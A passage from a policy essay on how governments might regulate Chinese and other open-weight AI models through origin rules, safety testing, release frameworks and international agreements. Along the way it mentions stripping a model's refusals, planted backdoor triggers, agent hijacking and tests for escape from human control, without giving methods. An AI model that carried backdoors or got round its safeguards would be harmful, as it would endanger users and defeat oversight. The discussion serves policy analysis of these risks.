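The trade in Claude access in China is better evidence, because Anthropic's block there pushed many users towards anonymous resellers. But those users thought Claude was better for coding than anything they could get legally. The Ohio bank could replace Teller with a product built on an American model, so it would have much less reason to break the law.

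Most companies also have money, customers and a reputation to lose, which makes them more likely to obey rules than a determined attacker. The chip trade offers an example. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after a new American rule in November 2026, sellers of Nvidia chips told smaller cloud companies they would not supply any that rented capacity to Chinese firms. Downloading a model secretly is easier than secretly buying a warehouse of chips, but a bank would still have to hide the model from its auditors, examiners and staff.

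American technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned in a July 2026 letter that broad limits on open models would make businesses more dependent on proprietary providers, TechRepublic reports. The signatories have commercial interests in the outcome, but ordinary companies do seem more likely to switch to those providers than to use hidden copies of open models. Switching would raise their costs and reduce their choice, but it would also mean that more use takes place on servers that someone monitors.

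Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce some risks and wants governments to add controls to AI chips. Future chips could, for example, keep tamper-proof records of large training runs. Older chips without such controls would stay in use for years, and governments could abuse a power to switch off computers. Records of large training runs would also miss the removal of a model's refusals, which Gomes says takes very little computation.

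### What each tool can achieve

Rules on domestic companies work best against carelessness, because a careless company usually wants to stay within the law. An attacker who already commits crimes is unlikely to comply with requirements such as keeping an inventory. The rules help consumers when someone has a duty to prevent the harm or pay for it.

| Tool | Careless business use | Harm to consumers | Deliberate attack |
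|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on hosting sites | Remove malicious files and warn about known flaws | Little direct effect | Slow the spread of new copies |
| Duties on clouds | Add filters and basic security | Help if the cloud runs the model | Raise costs and help police, mainly for large models |
| Procurement conditions | Strong effect on government suppliers | Protect people who use public services | Almost none |
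| Bank and hospital rules | Strong effect if regulators enforce them | Strong effect within those sectors | Make victims harder to attack |
| Product liability | Rewards careful testing | Pays for injury and damage, but not most financial losses | Almost none |
| Inventories | Help companies find and replace flawed models | Make it easier to trace a fault | Almost none |

Sector rules may protect better against attackers by improving their targets' defences than by restricting the models. For example, fixing the security deficiencies that regulators found at South Korean financial companies would make an attack harder whether the criminals used GLM-5.3, an American model or no AI.

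## Should the law look at where a model comes from or at what it does?

Laws against misuse should be based on what a model does, because a dangerous open model helps a criminal just as much whichever country it comes from. Origin is a better basis for rules for foreign companies that hold users' data, and for a few government systems where a hidden flaw could be disastrous.

The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and American officials discussed banning Chinese models. Some members of Congress want rules based on the developer's country. Some of their critics would put every capable model through the same safety tests, while others would leave open models largely alone.

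### The comparison with Huawei

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it anyway, and Congress later paid to replace it. The committees see the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI. Police forces, farmers and power companies were already using DJI drones widely when the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

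The committees' chairmen think AI could be even harder to remove than a radio on a tower, which an engineer can find. A company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product without mentioning the original. The chairmen also object that Chinese developers answer to Beijing. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes this point more strongly, saying that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector".

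Cheap imports could also give Beijing leverage. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". An anonymous lawyer quoted in a Nikkei Asia article, republished by KrASIA, said open-source AI was probably becoming China's new "chokehold", alongside rare earths.

The comparison with Huawei works best for how hard the technology is to replace. DoorDash, for example, estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months. A company that has trained a Chinese model on its own records would have to repeat that training on another model and test the result.

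Looking at where a model comes from works less well when the concern is foreign control. A phone network needs spare parts and security updates from its supplier, but downloaded weights run without any help from their developer. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's CSET told Nikkei Asia that a Chinese open model on a company's own machines "simply cannot" send data to Beijing. A hijacked agent with internet access could still send data there. Beijing could stop future releases, but it couldn't switch off the copies of Qwen that Airbnb already runs.

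Washington has more power over foreign users of closed American models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a possible jailbreak, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, two policy analysts writing in Lawfare. A Brazilian company worried only about losing access to its model would be safer with a downloaded Chinese model than with a closed American one. Chinese legal scholars cited by the Jamestown Foundation make the same argument for open weights, since a provider can cut off access to any closed model, including a Chinese one.

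The risk of a backdoor is a better reason to consider origin. Jason Corso, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that a backdoor was "theoretically possible" but that current models do not reliably retain such triggers. Khilar's planted triggers, however, worked nearly every time, at least in small models. Since testing can't rule out a backdoor, a defence ministry has good reason to avoid a model from a hostile state. The concern is weaker for a restaurant's booking assistant, where a backdoor would do much less harm.

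People can also fear dependence on Chinese models without supporting a ban. Hsu, in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula*, expects Beijing to limit foreign access to its best models but calls an American ban a mistake. He wants the United States and its allies to build their own open models at scale. Companies would then have an alternative, which rural carriers lacked when they chose Huawei for its price.

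### Who runs the server?

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, thinks the safety question is about "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, Semafor reports. This is a good rule for privacy. It would treat DeepSeek's own app as foreign and an American company's private copy of DeepSeek as domestic. It would also treat a Chinese company's server in Virginia as foreign, because the operator may still have to answer to Beijing.

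The rule does little about misuse, agent hijacking or political slant, because a change of server doesn't remove them.

### One safety test for every model

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes admitting any capable model to the American market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Authorities could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. CAISI could run the system through approved auditors, as one bill proposes. Alternatively, an industry body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers could run it, as Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested.

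Anthropic also wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It says that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It adds that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this has never been Anthropic's goal.

A developer with no American office could refuse to take part. CAISI could still buy access to the developer's hosted service, or download the weights once they were public. MacCarthy points out that if the model failed, the government could act against the American hosting sites and cloud providers that distributed it.

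This would keep a failed model out of most American products, but it wouldn't undo the release. Testing before publication requires the developer to wait. UK AISI and CAISI had time to assess Kimi K3 because Moonshot published the weights 11 days after launching the service, though it could have published them on the first day.

The proposal also doesn't specify which version of the model to test. If CAISI tests an open model with its refusals intact, the result will reveal little about what a criminal could do after removing them. If CAISI removes them first, a model that is very good at hacking will probably fail, whether it is Chinese or American. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because its developer can add external filters. A test applied equally to all countries could therefore still favour closed models, including Anthropic's.

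MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. But distillation takes much more work and produces a different model, often a weaker one. Someone with the weights can alter the original model and share the altered copy for anyone to download.

The table shows how each kind of rule would treat four cases in the United States.

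| Case | Rule based on origin | Same safety test for all | Rule based on who runs the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Barred | Allowed if the model passes | Restricted |
| Airbnb's copies of Qwen | Barred | Allowed if the model passes | Allowed |
| GLM-5.3 on an American cloud | Barred | Probably barred if testers remove its refusals | Allowed |
| An equally capable American open model on the same cloud | Allowed | Same result as GLM-5.3 | Allowed |

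The Just Security article proposes handling complaints about copying separately. An American company could take its case to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. This route would at least require evidence in each case, but it may not help much against distillation, because breaking a model's terms of use does not necessarily infringe any of those rights.

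### Testing first and restricting Chinese models later

A rival plan, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also starts with tests but ends with restrictions on Chinese developers. Its author, who previously led AI diplomacy at the State Department, thinks an immediate ban would fail because nobody can recall downloaded weights. A ban without published evidence would also look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

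Under the plan, CAISI would regularly test Chinese models and publish the results. It would then write standards with American developers, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The standards would be voluntary at first, but cloud companies and federal buyers could write them into contracts. The American government's rules for protecting sensitive but unclassified information also started as guidance and later became a condition of defence contracts. The author estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation.

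The results would guide restrictions under the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers. The department could ban one company's products, as it did with Kaspersky, or restrict a whole category, as it did in January 2025 for certain technology in internet-connected cars from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI could restrict some models and uses while allowing others.

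This plan deals with a gap in what buyers know. Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it. It now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves evaluation to the customer. Published tests would help that customer even if they led to no restrictions.

Test results can be slow to come out, however. According to *Red Lines*, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but Commerce Department leaders hesitated for months to publish the results. The paper recommends that the department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. That deadline would prevent long delays but could cause mistakes, like the misleadingly low score that Japan's AI Safety Institute first gave GLM-5.3.

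The plan also treats countries less equally than its standards suggest. Any model could pass or fail, but only a Chinese developer would face the trade restrictions. One standard would test for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, a test that an American model is unlikely to fail. The author wants tighter export controls and sanctions to weaken China's AI developers, so a Chinese company that passed every test could still be a target.

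### The case for keeping open models available

In July 2026, start-ups and large technology companies wrote two letters opposing restrictions. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other signatories published the first on 22 July. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, and called a ban "a tax on intelligence", according to the Atlantic Council. The survey covered founders in Y Combinator's network, so it doesn't show how common open-weight models are among American businesses generally.

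Microsoft (2026) organised the second letter, dated 24 July. Its signatories argued that researchers can find and fix more weaknesses when they can examine a model, and asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI was among the later signatories, although it had asked the White House in 2025 to ban some Chinese models.

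Many signatories of the open weights letter would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) notes that companies running their own models, unlike Google and Amazon, have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. The general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI wrote the Atlantic Council article calling for governments to regulate "conduct, not code". These financial interests are a reason to ask for evidence, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

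Many companies adopted these models when American alternatives were available, which is good evidence that the models save money. The Cato Institute also argues that foreign competition makes American developers improve. Its main example is Google's Gemma 3, which roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 while using 3% of the processing power. But Gemma 3 came out less than two months after R1, so Google had probably done much of the work before R1 appeared.

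Cato's research argument is stronger. DeepSeek showed that training Meta's Llama on answers from DeepSeek's own model greatly improved Llama, and American engineers could study and use the technique. Cato also expects different models to find different security flaws, so a defender allowed to use only American models could miss some. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after a break-in at the company supports the general point that defenders benefit from having a choice of models.

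Companies disagree about whether wide access makes people safer. Nvidia told Axios that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). That is correct, but a developer can close an attacker's account only if the attacker depends on the developer's service. Anthropic doubts that open access always helps defenders more than attackers. It worries that AI could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years. That danger is hard to measure safely, so neither side has strong evidence about it.

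#### Is it protectionism?

The Just Security proposal for universal testing calls safety a "smokescreen for protectionism" when officials reject Chinese open models but accept equally risky American ones. One way to check a rule is to ask whether it would also apply to a domestic model with the same weakness. A ban on all Chinese models fails this check if its purpose is to prevent hacking, because it would leave an equally dangerous American model on sale. A rule that keeps intelligence files away from companies under Chinese control can pass, because the risk is the foreign state's legal power over the company.

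American officials have added to the suspicion of protectionism. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that the State Department told American embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. If Kenya's government hears such warnings from diplomats whose country sells rival models, it may reasonably want to see test results for American models too.

#### Open release as sharing

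China presents its open models as a contribution to poorer countries. In Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Jamestown reports that 29 countries joined as founding members. Jamestown compares it to the development bank China created a decade earlier, except that it mainly offers access to models.

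Chinese writers describe other motives. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt the models to accept the technical standards that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said his company had to publish its models to gain trust, because Americans "just don't accept your API". Luong adds an industrial motive, since cheap open models spread AI through Chinese factories, whose data then help improve later models.

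These motives don't cancel the benefits. The Chinese government can't take back the copy of Qwen3 that Sunbird AI adapted to Ugandan languages, though Uganda has no say in whether Alibaba publishes the next version.

### Do safety rules at home only help foreign rivals?

Some opponents of regulation say that strict American rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 that foreign laboratories had an advantage because American ones faced "many additional restrictions on training data", and he asked for these to be eased, KrASIA reports. Meta published an open model that week.

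A third article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That is plausible, because most governments and universities can't afford to train their own. But this is an argument against banning American open models, and requiring tests would restrict them much less. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about three weeks, and people still downloaded them in large numbers once they were released.

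Rostoum argues in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* that the United States can't keep restricting open releases by its own laboratories and blame distillation for making it less competitive. But most leading American companies chose to keep their best models closed, and the federal safety review reportedly excludes open weights, so federal safety rules can't explain much of China's lead in open models.

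The usual reply to the race argument is that a country can apply its rules to everyone who sells there. China already does this with chatbots. A writer in Lawfare says China's registration system works "by eliminating everyone else", leaving only companies that comply. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the United States could also regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as they believe China and European countries do. MacCarthy says the United States could offer China access to its market in talks about safety.

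The reply works well for hosted services and companies with American customers, but less well for a lab that gives away its weights and has no sales to lose. China's version also relies on a national system for blocking websites, which few democracies would want to copy.

Lawmakers can create unfairness through the thresholds they choose. California's SB 53 exempts Z.ai from its main duties because the company's revenue is too low, no matter how capable its models are. The EU applies the same systemic-risk threshold to Z.ai and OpenAI.

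### When is a model too dangerous to publish?

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The paper proposes releasing models in stages, widening access only after the developer has shown that the risks are manageable.

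Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI set out a more detailed method in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They would count an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because an open model's developer can't monitor users or add filters later. They recommend that, before release, the developer remove the safeguards, train the model for harmful tasks, measure what it can do and compare the result with tools that are already available. A model that offers little beyond those tools adds little risk.

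The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

- Green means the risk is acceptable even after someone alters the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow means the developer should limit access, for example to approved researchers or a hosted service, or release the model in stages.
- Red means the developer should suspend the release.

The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but does not assign it to a zone. Z.ai may have judged that the benefit to defenders was worth the risk. Outsiders can't check that judgement against the framework because it gives no numerical limits.

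The framework also accounts for how well a society can withstand attacks. This makes sense for a hosted service, which a developer can restrict to certain countries. But an open release reaches every country at once, so a limit based on well-defended banks in Singapore could leave a poorly defended hospital elsewhere exposed.

Several small increases in risk can also add up. If each of twelve releases raised the number of serious attacks by 5%, the total increase would be about 80%:

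1.05^12 ≈ 1.80

Each release might look acceptable on its own. The framework therefore asks developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

Some Chinese scholars want legally binding limits. Jamestown reports that Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, proposed registration for basic open models and security assessments for frontier ones. Developers would generally not publish technology critical to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any model whose published weights could help people find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, this ban would have blocked the release of GLM-5.3 and probably many American open models.

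### Joint testing and international proposals

Governments have started to share tests, but none of the joint arrangements can stop a release.

| Arrangement | Who has joined | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | The British and American testing bodies | Can publish findings but can't delay a release |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | The United States and nine other governments, including the United Kingdom | Shares testing methods |
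| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, plus the European Commission's president, at publication | None; asks states to explore a new institution |
| Paris Declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | Voluntary promises |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, led by China | Promotes cooperation and access to AI, with no known power over releases |

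*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the ten-government network produce regular joint assessments. The joint test of Kimi K3 took only days, and the article counts it as the first separate assessment of a Chinese model by Britain's AISI. Results from several countries would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism, and regular joint tests of American open models would make the evidence even more convincing.

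The Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched their initiative on 21 September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This is more cautious than some accounts, which present the initiative as a plan for an international oversight body. The signatories also call for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators.

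The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The statement remains open to others and doesn't mention open weights. An institution that verified only what companies do on their own servers would miss most of what happens to a model like GLM-5.3.

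The Paris Declaration of 9 November goes a little further on this point. Britain, France and Japan signed it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies acknowledged the risk of people removing safeguards from open models but promised no specific action against it. They promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies.

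The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. This could help countries without their own testing body, such as Uganda. No Chinese developer signed, so the collection may depend on others to test Chinese models. Norway will keep working on the subject in 2027, when it leads Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

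An effective system would need both the United States and China. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and include even the Chinese Communist Party. It thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already cooperate against online child abuse and scam centres. Sharing unreleased models would be harder because each government sees the other's AI as a military and commercial threat. The two governments could start by agreeing on what to test and publishing the results, since neither would have to hand over model weights.
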